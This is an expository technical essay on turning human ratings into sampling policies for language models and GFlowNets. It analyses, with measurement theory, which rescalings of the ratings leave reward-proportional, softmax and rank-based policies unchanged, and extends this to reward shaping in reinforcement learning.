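# Sampling in proportion to human ratings: which rescalings of the ratings change the policy

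## Human ratings, scale types and policies that sample by score

Developers of language models often ask people to score a model's answers, for instance from 1 to 5, and then adjust the model to favour answers with good scores. The model could always give the best-scoring answer, or it could vary its answers and give good ones more often than poor ones. One simple way to vary them is to make an answer's frequency proportional to its score, so that an answer scored 4 appears twice as often as one scored 2. This rule assumes that a 4 represents twice as much of something as a 2, but raters may have meant only that one answer is better than the other, or that it is better by two equal steps. Measurement theory studies which calculations such numbers justify.

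### From ratings to probabilities

A language model can produce many different answers to a question or instruction (a prompt), and the user sees one sampled from them. A policy assigns a probability to each possible answer. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on training reasoning models, uses the word in this sense. If a prompt had only three possible answers, the policy would be a list of three numbers that add up to one. Training starts from a reference policy, p0, which is usually the model as it was before the ratings came in. In the examples below, p0 gives every answer the same probability.

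Most of the rules compared here follow one recipe. Write s(y) for the rating of answer y. A weight function w turns that rating into a sampling weight, and the policy π multiplies the weight by the reference probability and divides by the total:

π(y) = p0(y) · w(s(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(y′) · w(s(y′)), summed over all answers y′.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. It also means only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying every weight by seven leaves the probabilities unchanged.

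Suppose three answers A, B and C have ratings 2, 4 and 5. The rules then give these probabilities, in per cent and with rounding:

| Rule | Weight | A (2) | B (4) | C (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated answer | everything on the top rating | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reward-proportional | s | 18.2 | 36.4 | 45.5 |
| Power, α = 2 | s^α | 8.9 | 35.6 | 55.6 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | exp(s/τ) | 3.5 | 25.9 | 70.5 |
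| Proportional to percentile | share of answers rated no higher | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

A system that maximises only the average rating ends up always picking the highest-rated answer. The average rating under a policy is Σ π(y)s(y), a weighted average of the ratings, so it cannot exceed the highest rating. Only a policy that puts all its probability on C reaches 5. Liu and colleagues class PPO and GRPO, two standard training algorithms, as reward-maximising, and say that they tend to concentrate probability on a single high-reward kind of answer.

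The reward-proportional policy samples the three answers with probabilities 2/11, 4/11 and 5/11. An answer rated zero would have probability zero, and a negative rating would make the formula invalid. The power rule adds an adjustable exponent, α. At α = 0 it gives the reference policy, at α = 1 it gives the reward-proportional policy, and as α grows it approaches always picking the top-rated answer.

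The softmax policy uses exponentials, so a rating can be negative or zero without trouble. Divide the probability of one answer by that of another, with p0 uniform, and Z drops out:

π(y)/π(y′) = exp((s(y) − s(y′))/τ).

When a policy samples in proportion to exp(rating/τ), the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their ratings. At τ = 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by about 2.72, whether the ratings are 5 and 4 or 2 and 1. Under the reward-proportional policy, an option rated 2 is twice as likely to be sampled as one rated 1, but an option rated 5 is only 1.25 times as likely as one rated 4. Raising the temperature τ reduces the effect of rating differences, which makes the exponential policy flatter.

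The phrase "in proportion to reward" can mislead in this literature. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as sampling answers in proportion to their rewards, and Liu and colleagues use nearly the same phrase. But both papers weight answers by exp(βr), where r is the reward, which gives the softmax policy with τ = 1/β. *FlowRL* sets β to 15, so one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e^15, or about 3.3 million.

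The last group of rules depends only on ranks. An answer's percentile is the share of the reference policy's answers that are rated no higher than it: one third for A, two thirds for B and one for C. Weighting answers by any function of their percentile gives a rank-based policy, and the table shows the simplest one. Another rank-based rule draws two answers from p0 and keeps the better one. It returns C unless both draws miss C, so C has probability 1 − 4/9 = 5/9. It returns A only if both draws are A, which has probability 1/9, and B has the remaining 3/9. Neither policy would change if C's rating rose from 5 to 500.

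### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a machine-learning sampler that learns to build objects step by step, producing each one with probability proportional to its score, called the reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, with drug discovery as the motivating case. Chemists often score candidate molecules with a cheap simulation instead of an expensive laboratory test. Because the simulation may be wrong, choosing a batch of near-copies of the top-scoring molecule is risky.

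In this construction, probability flows like water through pipes. Water enters at the start of the building process and leaves at each finished object at a rate equal to that object's reward. At every junction in between, inflow equals outflow. The sampler picks each next step with a probability equal to that step's share of the water leaving the current junction. In the example, 11 units enter and 2, 4 and 5 units leave at A, B and C. Suppose A and B begin with the same word and C with another. The first branch carries 6 units and the second 5, so the sampler reaches B with probability 6/11 × 4/6 = 4/11, which is B's share of the total reward.

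Molecules complicate this because a chemist can assemble the same molecule in many orders. Bengio and colleagues prove that a method that counted each order as a separate object would favour a molecule with n assembly orders by a factor of n. The flow version avoids this bias by adding up all the inflows into each partial molecule. In their test on molecules that might bind to a particular protein, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct molecular frameworks with a score above 8, compared with fewer than 100 for MARS, a random-search method.

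The theorem guarantees sampling in proportion to whatever positive number the designer supplies. Supplying s gives the reward-proportional policy, and supplying exp(s/τ) gives the softmax policy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two families of methods by this choice. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning samples in proportion to the exponential of the accumulated reward, while a GFlowNet samples in proportion to the final reward itself. The sampler does not determine the weight function, so the choice needs some other basis. Bengio and colleagues treat the power and the temperature as practical controls on how selective the sampler should be. In one run they raised the reward to the fourth power, which shifted the output towards better molecules.

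### KL divergence

Several of these rules come with a claim about how far a policy strays from some other policy, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw answers from π, note for each one the logarithm of how many times more probable π makes it than q does, and take the average:

D(π‖q) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree on every answer and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the reward-proportional policy in the example to the uniform reference is 0.062, and from the policy that always picks C to the uniform reference it is log 3, about 1.10. Reversing the order of the policies changes the result. The divergence from the uniform policy to the reward-proportional one is 0.070, and from the uniform policy to the always-C policy it is infinite, because the uniform policy gives probability to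 answers that the always-C policy never picks.

The softmax policy is the policy that maximises the average rating minus τ times its KL divergence from p0. Training methods also use KL divergence to pull a model towards a target. Zhu and colleagues minimise the divergence from the model's policy to the target. They choose that direction because they can draw samples from the model but not from the target.

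### Stevens's scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its members still disagreed in their final report in 1940. One of them held that a law linking sensation to the strength of a stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what adding two sensations means. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had debated, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He proposed that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different types of scale.

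The types differ in which comparisons the measurer can carry out. Numbers on football shirts serve only to distinguish players, and Stevens called such a scale nominal. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They record who beat whom but not by how much, so any strictly increasing recoding, such as replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 50, preserves the same information. Stevens's own example was the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank by seeing which one scratches which.

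Celsius temperature is measured on an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but the zero is a convention. Replacing each reading s with a·s + b, where a is positive, preserves all the information in the measurements. Converting to Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8, add 32) is one such change. Length is measured on a ratio scale because its zero is not a convention. Only the unit can be chosen, and changing it, as from metres to feet, multiplies every length by the same positive constant.

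Stevens later added the log-interval scale, which applies to positive numbers and allows any rescaling of s to a·s^b, with a and b positive. Squaring the numbers, for example, changes their ratios but keeps equal ratios equal. In 1959 Stevens thought nobody had ever used such a scale. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, reply that classical physics has many log-interval scales, which physicists treat as ratio scales by fixing the exponents by convention.

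Stevens judged that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal. Strictly, that rules out means and standard deviations, but Stevens declined to ban them because they often led to useful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using Stevens's scale types to guide data analysis. Narens and Luce object more narrowly that intuition cannot establish what type of scale a procedure yields. Stevens had people assign numbers directly to the strength of their sensations and assumed that the results formed a ratio scale, which Narens and Luce say has proved extremely difficult to defend. Their objection is the more troublesome one for anyone who wants to compute with human ratings.

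Perrier (2025) applies the classification to AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, placing leaderboard ranks on an ordinal scale, a hypothetical capability score from a statistical test model on an interval scale, and energy consumption on a ratio scale.

### Admissible transformations and meaningfulness

An admissible transformation is a recoding that preserves everything the measurement established. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) define a numerical statement as meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it.

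Take the claim that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The algebra shows how general the trouble is. For the ratio to survive a recoding as + b, it must be true that

20a + b = 2(10a + b),

which simplifies to b = 2b and so to b = 0. Any shift of the zero destroys the claim. On the Kelvin scale, whose zero is not a convention, the ratio is 293.15 to 283.15, so the warmer day is about 3.5 per cent hotter.

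Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius preserves ratios of temperature differences, though not ratios of the temperatures themselves. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, the temperature reaches 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit on three days. The first rise is 0.95 times the second, and the ratio is the same in Celsius because subtraction removes the added constant and division cancels the multiplier.

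Suppes and Zinnes accept that the claim about 20 and 10 becomes definite once the speaker names the Celsius scale, but they answer that such a statement describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. They also grant that invariance, the test in their definition, may be necessary for meaningfulness without being sufficient. Narens and Luce write that it is "by no means clear" when the test is adequate.

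By the same definition, a policy is meaningful if no admissible transformation of the ratings changes any of its probabilities. This requirement is strict because probabilities can't be rescaled. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes classify probability as an absolute scale, like a count, with no unit or zero to choose. Any arbitrary choice in the rating scale must therefore cancel out when the policy is computed from the ratings.

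GFlowNets often start from numbers that meet this requirement. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) note that the reward often represents a physical quantity, such as how strongly a drug binds, or a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Statisticians commonly know a posterior only up to a constant factor, and dividing by Z removes that factor. The case is less clear for the simulated binding scores in the 2021 molecule experiment, which Bengio and colleagues rescaled so that most fell between 0 and 10, to keep the reward positive. If the rescaling moved the zero as well as the unit, it changed how strongly the sampler preferred one molecule to another.

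Whoever designs a rating scale chooses its zero point. A form with five boxes can number them 1 to 5 or 0 to 4. If answers B and A get ratings of 4 and 2 on the first form, the same ticks give them 3 and 1 on the second. A policy that samples in proportion to reward would then choose B three times as often as A, instead of twice as often. Because such a policy depends on the ratios of the ratings, it suits human ratings only if those ratios are meaningful.

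## Which rescalings leave each policy unchanged

Renumbering a rating scale from 1–5 to 0–4 changes the reward-proportional policy but not the softmax policy. The same condition determines whether any recoding changes either policy. The temperature τ and the exponent α are held fixed here, although choosing new values for them after a recoding can sometimes undo its effect.

### The general condition

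Let f be the recoding, so that f(s) replaces the rating s. An answer y had probability p0(y)·w(s)/Z before the change and has p0(y)·w(f(s))/Z′ after it, where Z′ is the new total. If p0(y) is positive, the two probabilities are equal exactly when

w(f(s)) = k · w(s), where k = Z′/Z.

So a recoding that preserves the policy must multiply every weight by the same number k. The reverse also holds, because only the ratios between weights matter. The policy therefore stays the same exactly when the ratio w(f(s))/w(s) is the same for every answer that the reference policy can produce. (An answer with zero weight has no such ratio. Its weight simply has to stay at zero.)

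The condition applies only to ratings that occur. Suppose a checker gives 5 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. Squaring turns these into 25 and 0. This multiplies the only positive weight by 5, so the reward-proportional policy doesn't change. If the checker also gives some answers a 3, squaring multiplies their weight by 3 and the weight of correct answers by 5, so the policy changes. A recoding is safe in general only if it meets the condition for any set of ratings people might give.

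### What each rule tolerates

For the reward-proportional policy, the weight is the rating itself, so the condition is f(s) = k·s. Only multiplication by a positive constant leaves this policy unchanged. For the power rule, the condition is f(s)^α = k·s^α. Taking the α-th root gives f(s) = k^(1/α)·s, so the same rescalings leave the policy unchanged.

For the softmax policy the condition is exp(f(s)/τ) = k·exp(s/τ), and taking logarithms gives

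f(s) = s + τ log k.

Since k can be any positive number, τ log k can be any real number. So every shift leaves the policy unchanged, and no other recoding does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses the same fact as a lemma.

Under a rank-based rule, an answer's weight depends on the other answers' ratings as well as its own. If f is strictly increasing, then f(s′) ≤ f(s) exactly when s′ ≤ s, so the set of answers rated no higher than a given answer doesn't change, and neither does that answer's percentile. Merging two ratings, for instance by turning both 4 and 5 into "good", raises the percentile of the answers that had a 4. The rule that picks the highest-rated answer is unchanged by even more rescalings, because it depends only on which answers are rated highest.

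Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, rely on this tolerance of rescaling when they train neural networks to plan delivery routes and solve similar problems. Their method replaces the numerical scores with a record of which of two solutions scored higher. They note that multiplying the scores by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change these comparisons. Neither does any other strictly increasing transformation of the scores.

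| Rule (τ and α fixed) | Recodings that never change the policy |
|---|---|
| Reward-proportional | multiplication by a positive constant |
| Power | multiplication by a positive constant |
| Softmax | addition of a constant |
| Proportional to percentile | any strictly increasing recoding |
| Highest-rated answer | any strictly increasing recoding |

The next table shows how large the changes can be for three answers that are rated 1, 3 and 5 and are equally likely under the reference policy. Each cell gives the answers' probabilities in that order.

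| Recoding | New ratings | Proportional | Power, α = 2 | Softmax, τ = 1 | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 5 | 0.111, 0.333, 0.556 | 0.029, 0.257, 0.714 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 0.167, 0.333, 0.500 |
| Subtract 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 0.333, 0.667 | 0, 0.200, 0.800 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 0.167, 0.333, 0.500 |
| Subtract 3 | −2, 0, 2 | undefined | 0.500, 0, 0.500 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 0.167, 0.333, 0.500 |
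| Double | 2, 6, 10 | 0.111, 0.333, 0.556 | 0.029, 0.257, 0.714 | 0.000, 0.018, 0.982 | 0.167, 0.333, 0.500 |
| Square | 1, 9, 25 | 0.029, 0.257, 0.714 | 0.001, 0.115, 0.884 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 0.167, 0.333, 0.500 |

The power rule gives its worst results when 3 is subtracted from the ratings. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the worst answer becomes as likely as the best one, and the middle answer's probability falls to zero. The formula still produces valid probabilities, so a programmer might not notice the problem.

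The constants in these results can differ from one prompt to the next, because each prompt has its own total Z. If one rater marks all the answers to a prompt and gives each a point less than other raters would, the softmax policy for that prompt does not change. Pan and colleagues prove more generally that adding any function of the problem to the reward leaves the softmax policy unchanged. The reward-proportional policy is instead unchanged when the rater gives every answer half the points that other raters would. Either policy can change if a harsh rater marks some of the answers to a prompt and a mild rater marks the rest.

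### Adding a constant mixes in the reference policy

When someone adds b to every rating, the reward-proportional policy changes in a simple way. Let m be the mean rating under the reference policy, m = Σ p0(y)s(y). This is also the total Z for this rule, so π(y) = p0(y)s(y)/m. After the shift the total is m + b, because the reference probabilities sum to one, and the new policy is

π_b(y) = p0(y)(s(y) + b)/(m + b).

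Splitting the numerator in two gives

π_b(y) = [m/(m + b)] · π(y) + [b/(m + b)] · p0(y).

For positive b, this is equivalent to sampling each answer from the old policy with probability m/(m + b) and otherwise from the reference policy, which doesn't depend on the ratings. In the example m is 3, so adding 3 gives an even mixture. The ratings become 4, 6 and 8, and the probabilities become 0.222, 0.333 and 0.444, each halfway between its old value and one third. The middle answer stays at 0.333 for any such b because its rating equals the mean.

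Subtracting a constant from the ratings moves the policy away from the reference. With b = −1, the formula gives 1.5 times the old policy minus half the reference policy, so the lowest-rated answer gets 1.5 × 0.111 − 0.5 × 0.333 = 0. Subtracting any more would make that probability negative. With b = −3, the denominator m + b is zero and the formula is undefined. Training programs often subtract the average rating to centre the ratings on zero, which always makes the denominator zero for the reward-proportional policy.

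The mixture is most damaging when there are very many answers and few of them are good. Suppose a prompt has a million possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy. Raters tick the top box for ten excellent answers and the bottom box for the rest. On a form numbered 0 to 4, the poor answers have zero weight, so the policy always gives an excellent answer. On a form numbered 1 to 5, the ten excellent answers have a combined weight of 50 and the others a combined weight of 999,990, so the policy gives an excellent answer only about once in 20,000 tries, even though the raters ticked the same boxes. This happens because m is only 0.00004 on the 0–4 form, so after adding 1, the old policy makes up only about 0.004% of the mixture.

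On the 1–5 form, the mean rating is at least 1 and no rating exceeds 5, so the reward-proportional policy can make an answer at most five times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The softmax policy also has a limit, e^4 or about 55 times at τ = 1, but adding a constant to every rating doesn't change it.

A trained language model is a much better starting point than a uniform choice among a million answers. If its answers average a rating of 3, adding 1 to every rating leaves three quarters of the weight on the old policy. The number of answers matters because it affects m. When good answers are rare and poor ones score close to zero, m is tiny, and even a shift that is small on the rating scale can be far larger than m. The GFlowNets described earlier are especially vulnerable to this because they search huge sets of molecules or sequences without a trained model to start from.

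### The same formula in evolution and genetic algorithms

In the simplest models of natural selection, each type's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. This is the reward-proportional policy, with the present population as the reference policy. Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman (2019), in *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics*, ask what kind of number fitness must be for such models to make sense. In the "adjusted replicator dynamics", a standard model, a type with share x and fitness f grows at the rate x(f − f̄)/f̄, where f̄ is the average fitness. Replacing f by af + b and cancelling a changes only the denominator, which becomes f̄ + b/a. If a is 1, the shift multiplies every change by f̄/(f̄ + b), which is the weight m/(m + b) from the mixing formula.

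A negative b can reverse the direction of evolution. In an example from Huttegger and colleagues, two types each score 1 when they meet their own kind and 0 when they meet the other, so the more common type spreads. Subtracting 0.4 from every score preserves this pattern. Subtracting 0.75 makes the denominator negative when each type makes up more than about 15 per cent of the population, and in that range the rarer type spreads instead. Subtracting 1.25 reverses the direction everywhere.

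In the ordinary replicator dynamics, a type grows at the rate x(f − f̄), with no such denominator, so an added constant cancels and multiplying all fitnesses by a constant only changes the speed. If fitnesses stay fixed, the logarithm of the odds between two types grows at a rate equal to their difference in fitness. After time t the odds have been multiplied by exp((f − f′)t), which makes the population a softmax policy with τ = 1/t.

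Genetic algorithms use selection to solve engineering problems. They keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones more often and alter the copies at random. In *Boltzmann Weighted Selection Improves Performance of Genetic Algorithms*, de la Maza and Tidor (1991) compared copying in proportion to score with copying in proportion to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. They listed three practical advantages of the exponential rule: adding a constant to the scores makes no difference, changing their units is harmless as long as T changes with them, and negative scores cause no trouble. In *Boltzmann Selection Procedure*, de la Maza later examined proportional, exponential, power and one other selection rule for the first two properties, calling them translation invariance and scale invariance.

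The 1991 experiments also found that proportional selection grew weaker during the run, when it ought to have grown stricter. For each generation, de la Maza and Tidor calculated the temperature at which the exponential rule would match proportional selection most closely, and that temperature rose during the run. If m is the average score, a score of m + d has a weight proportional to 1 + d/m, which is close to exp(d/m) when d is small compared with m. Near the average, proportional selection therefore behaves like a softmax policy with temperature m, and m goes up as the population improves. The exponential rule solved their easiest pattern-finding problem in 12.0 generations on average, against 16.3 for proportional selection, and their hardest in 16.9 against 34.2. Some of that advantage must come from the temperature schedule, which they tuned in trial runs and which lowered T as the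 search went on.

Software for proportional selection must set a zero point for the scores. According to its documentation, *Class FitProportionateSelection* requires non-negative scores and assumes that 0 is the worst. *SelectPropFitM*, a function for the statistical language R, moves negative scores into the positive range, with a default offset of 1. If the lowest score lands on the offset, then −2, 0 and 2 become 1, 3 and 5, and the best solution has probability 0.556. With an offset of 0.1 it would have probability 0.651, so a default that few users will ever look at can affect how selective the search is.

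### Decisions in several steps

So far each answer has had a single rating. In a conversation or a game, an agent makes a series of decisions and may receive a reward after each one. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which may depend on chance. The return is the sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A policy now gives probabilities to the actions available in each state.

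Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the rewards preserve three kinds of policy:

- An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.
- A Boltzmann-rational policy gives each action a value, namely the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. It then applies the softmax rule to these values.
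- A maximum-entropy policy has the highest expected return plus τ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. It also applies the softmax rule, but to values that allow for its own random choices later on.

The softmax rule tolerates addition and nothing else. A change to the rewards is therefore harmless for a Boltzmann-rational policy if it moves the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, and this amount may vary from state to state. Potential shaping is a way of changing rewards that has exactly this effect. Choose a number Φ(x), called the potential, for every state x, with Φ = 0 for states where the task ends. Then add

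γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

to the reward for moving from state x to state x′.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and one state halfway through a task has a potential of 10, while all the others have 0. Entering the halfway state earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving it on the next step brings a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9 at the time of entry. The two cancel, so the potential doesn't make passing through the halfway state more attractive.

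The same thing happens along any path. Over T steps the added rewards sum to

γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x_0),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task ends, the final potential is zero. If it goes on for ever, γ^T shrinks to nothing. All that remains is −Φ(x_0), which is the same for every path from a given starting state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews this theorem, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

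Skalse and colleagues show that two kinds of change to the rewards, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, leave Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies unchanged. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, rewards of 1 and 3 can become 2 and 2. Multiplying the rewards changes these policies, as in the one-step case, because doubling the rewards doubles the differences between values and makes the policy favor higher-valued actions more strongly. Optimal policies stay the same under potential shaping, S′-redistribution, multiplication by a positive constant and any other change that leaves the same actions best in every state.

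In a one-step task, a strictly increasing rescaling never changes which answer is rated highest. In a task with several steps, it can change the optimal policy, because the rewards are added up. Suppose one way of handling a conversation gets ratings of 3, 3 and 3, and another gets 5, 2 and 1. Without discounting, the first has the higher total, 9 to 8. After squaring the ratings, the second has the higher total, 30 to 27.

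Potential shaping can also change the policy of an agent that samples actions in proportion to their values. Shaping subtracts Φ(x) from the value of every action in state x, so the mixing formula applies separately in each state, with b = −Φ(x). Bahrpeyma similarly warns that, for learning algorithms, the standard equivalence between shaping the rewards and changing the learner's initial estimates holds only if adding a constant to all the values in a state doesn't change how the learner chooses actions.

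Which changes leave the policy the same depends on the task. In the halfway-state example, if γ were 0.8 but the bonus for entering stayed at 9, the later penalty would be discounted to 8 and the detour would earn a net bonus of 1. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that shaping rewards for one discount factor can change the optimal policy under another, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. They prove a similar result for redistribution when the outcome probabilities change.

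### A constant at every step

In a task that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward leaves the softmax policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate point out that this is a case of potential shaping in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1), since γΦ − Φ then equals c. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, every potential is −10 and every return goes up by 10.

In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, and the argument fails. An episode of T steps gains

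c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

or simply cT without discounting. A positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

Renumbering a rating form can reverse an agent's behaviour. Suppose people rate every turn of a conversation, and an assistant can settle a question in either three good turns or seven poor ones. On a 1–5 form, good turns get 4 each and poor ones 2, so the short conversation totals 12 and the long one 14. On a 0–4 form, the same ratings become 3 and 1, so the short conversation totals 9 and the long one 7. A softmax policy over the totals at τ = 1 would favour the long conversation by about 7.4 to 1 on the first form and the short one by the same ratio on the second. This problem doesn't arise if people give one rating to the whole conversation and there is no discounting, because renumbering then shifts every conversation's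 total by the same amount.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a very small example of this problem. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state and end the episode early. The agent should keep going in the version where every reward is +1, but stop at once in the version where every reward is −1. Adding 2 to every reward turns the second version into the first.

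Larger experiments show the same effect. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studied agents that learn from demonstrations and are rewarded for behaving like the demonstrator. Agents whose rewards were always positive failed to learn the task in every environment tested and kept each episode going until the time limit. Agents whose rewards were always negative did better where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode, but where there were other ways, they often ended the episode early without finishing the task.

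The constant is hard to determine when rewards are learned from human comparisons. If people compare two clips of equal length, and the learning program assumes they prefer the one with the larger total reward, then adding a constant to every step changes both totals equally. The comparisons therefore contain no information about the constant. As *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes, the program's arbitrary choice of constant can then decide whether ending a task early looks desirable. One remedy is to treat a finished task as continuing forever with zero reward at each step. This gives zero a definite meaning, because the reward for each further step is compared with the zero earned after stopping.

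People's comparisons can supply the missing information if some of the clips end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested this by removing all pairs containing such clips from a set of human comparisons. The program based on the assumption that people compare total rewards then performed much worse, while the one based on the assumption that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour did not.

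## The view that ratings can be used directly as sampling weights

A reward-proportional policy stays the same only when every rating is multiplied by the same positive constant, so the ratios between ratings have to be meaningful. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed using human ratings directly as the reward, mainly to preserve diversity, which training for the highest score tends to reduce. Li, Luo and colleagues (2023) state this aim most plainly in *GFlowNets with Human Feedback*, where they seek a policy "strictly proportional to human ratings". They believed they were the first to train a GFlowNet on human feedback.

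### GFlowNets with Human Feedback

In this method, people score a sample of the model's finished attempts. A neural network called the reward network learns to predict these scores so that it can score attempts people haven't. The GFlowNet then trains on the predictions directly, with no exponent or temperature.

Li and colleagues also argue that scores carry more information than rankings. If a rater ranks several bad answers, one of them has to come first, and the ranking doesn't show that it is bad, as a score would. This is a good reason to want more than a ranking, but it doesn't show that the ratios between scores are meaningful. A rater who gives bad answers a 1 or 2 and good ones a 4 or 5 has already shown which answers are bad, whether or not a 4 is worth twice as much as a 2.

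The experiment used a simulated robot, a point on a plane that started at (0, 0) and took up to 12 steps. The two goals were at (5, 10) and (10, 5). After the last step, a labeller gave the final position one of five grades, with higher grades for positions closer to the goals. The GFlowNet learned to reach both goals. Versions of four standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, PPO and SAC), also trained on human scores, each learned to reach only one. The GFlowNet also found more distinct high-scoring paths and had a slightly higher average score.

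This is evidence that sampling can find answers that maximising misses, but it can't be used to compare weight functions. The two goals get the same grade, so every weight function gives them the same weight. SAC is a maximum-entropy method, so its ideal policy is a softmax policy and would visit both goals equally often. It found only one, so the failure must come from how it learned, not from the exponential weights.

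Li and colleagues report no runs with the grades numbered differently. To see what might have changed, suppose the robot can stop at 100 places: 2 with the top grade, 6 with the next, then 12, 20 and 60. If all the places are equally likely under the reference policy, the reward-proportional policy gives these results:

| Numbers for the five grades | Stops at a goal | Stops at a place with the worst grade |
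|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5.9% | 35.3% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11.4% | 0% |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 | 12.7% | 15.2% |

The robot reaches both goals equally often with any of these numberings, so an experimenter who checked only for that would see no difference. Also, a fixed rule set the grades according to distance, so nobody had to judge quality. Nothing in the set-up made a position with grade 4 twice as good as one with grade 2.

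In a second test, Li and colleagues added a wrong label at (7, 10) with a score of 6. The GFlowNet still found the correct answers, while the other methods tended towards the false one. Those methods earned a higher average reward because the reward included the mistake. If the grades ran from 1 to 5, the false label was one point above the best true score. Among three places with scores of 5, 5 and 6, a maximiser always picks the 6. The reward-proportional policy picks it 37.5% of the time, and a softmax policy picks it 57.6% of the time at τ = 1 and 37.9% at τ = 5. So a flat enough softmax policy picks the false label about as rarely as the proportional policy does. The proportional rule does better when the error is large. If the false score were 60, the proportional policy would pick it 86% of the time and the softmax policy at τ = 5 more than 99.9% of the time. This gives designers who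 expect a few wildly wrong scores a reason to avoid exponentials.

### Later systems that sample by score

Li and colleagues planned to train a large language model next. Later work on language models kept their argument for diversity but mostly stopped using the raw scores. *GFlowRL*, by Liu and colleagues, exponentiates its rewards, and *GDPO* (2024) learns its rewards from comparisons between pairs of answers.

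Recommender systems have stayed closer to the original idea. In *Generative Flow Network for Listwise Recommendation*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) train a model to assemble lists of films or short videos with probability proportional to each list's reward. For films, they first recode the ratings from 1 to 5 as 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. They then average the recoded ratings in a list and add a constant, partly to avoid dividing by zero. They chose the constant by trial, and 0.3 worked best for the films. A list of five-star films therefore has 11 times the weight of a list of one-star films (3.3 against 0.3), whereas with the raw ratings it would have 5 times the weight.

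On the video data, added constants from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference, with average rewards between 2.37 and 2.41. But in those tests the model chose the highest-scoring item at each step instead of sampling, so the rewards don't reflect most of the constant's effect on the probabilities.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GFlowGR*, apply the same principle to online shopping. In their example, an item scores 10 if the user liked it, 1 if the user clicked on it and 0 if the user never saw it. They warn that scoring unseen items 0 may exclude some the user would have wanted, so they add two other scores, one from a separate recommendation model and one for similarity to the item the user chose. The method has run in search advertising on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, since mid-2025, and they report a 0.4% rise in annual revenue. This suggests a policy built on hand-picked numbers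 can be useful, but the designers, not the users, chose the 10-to-1 ratio between a like and a click.

### Giving zero a meaning

The zero on a rating form is arbitrary only if the form leaves it undefined. A designer could number the bottom box 0 and label it "worthless, never show". An answer rated 0 would then have probability zero, as the raters intended. Renumbering the boxes from 1 to 5 would no longer be harmless, because it would give a positive probability to answers that raters had ruled out.

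If the ratings already form an interval scale, fixing the zero point makes it a ratio scale, so the ratings can be multiplied by a positive constant but not shifted. The reward-proportional policy is then meaningful.

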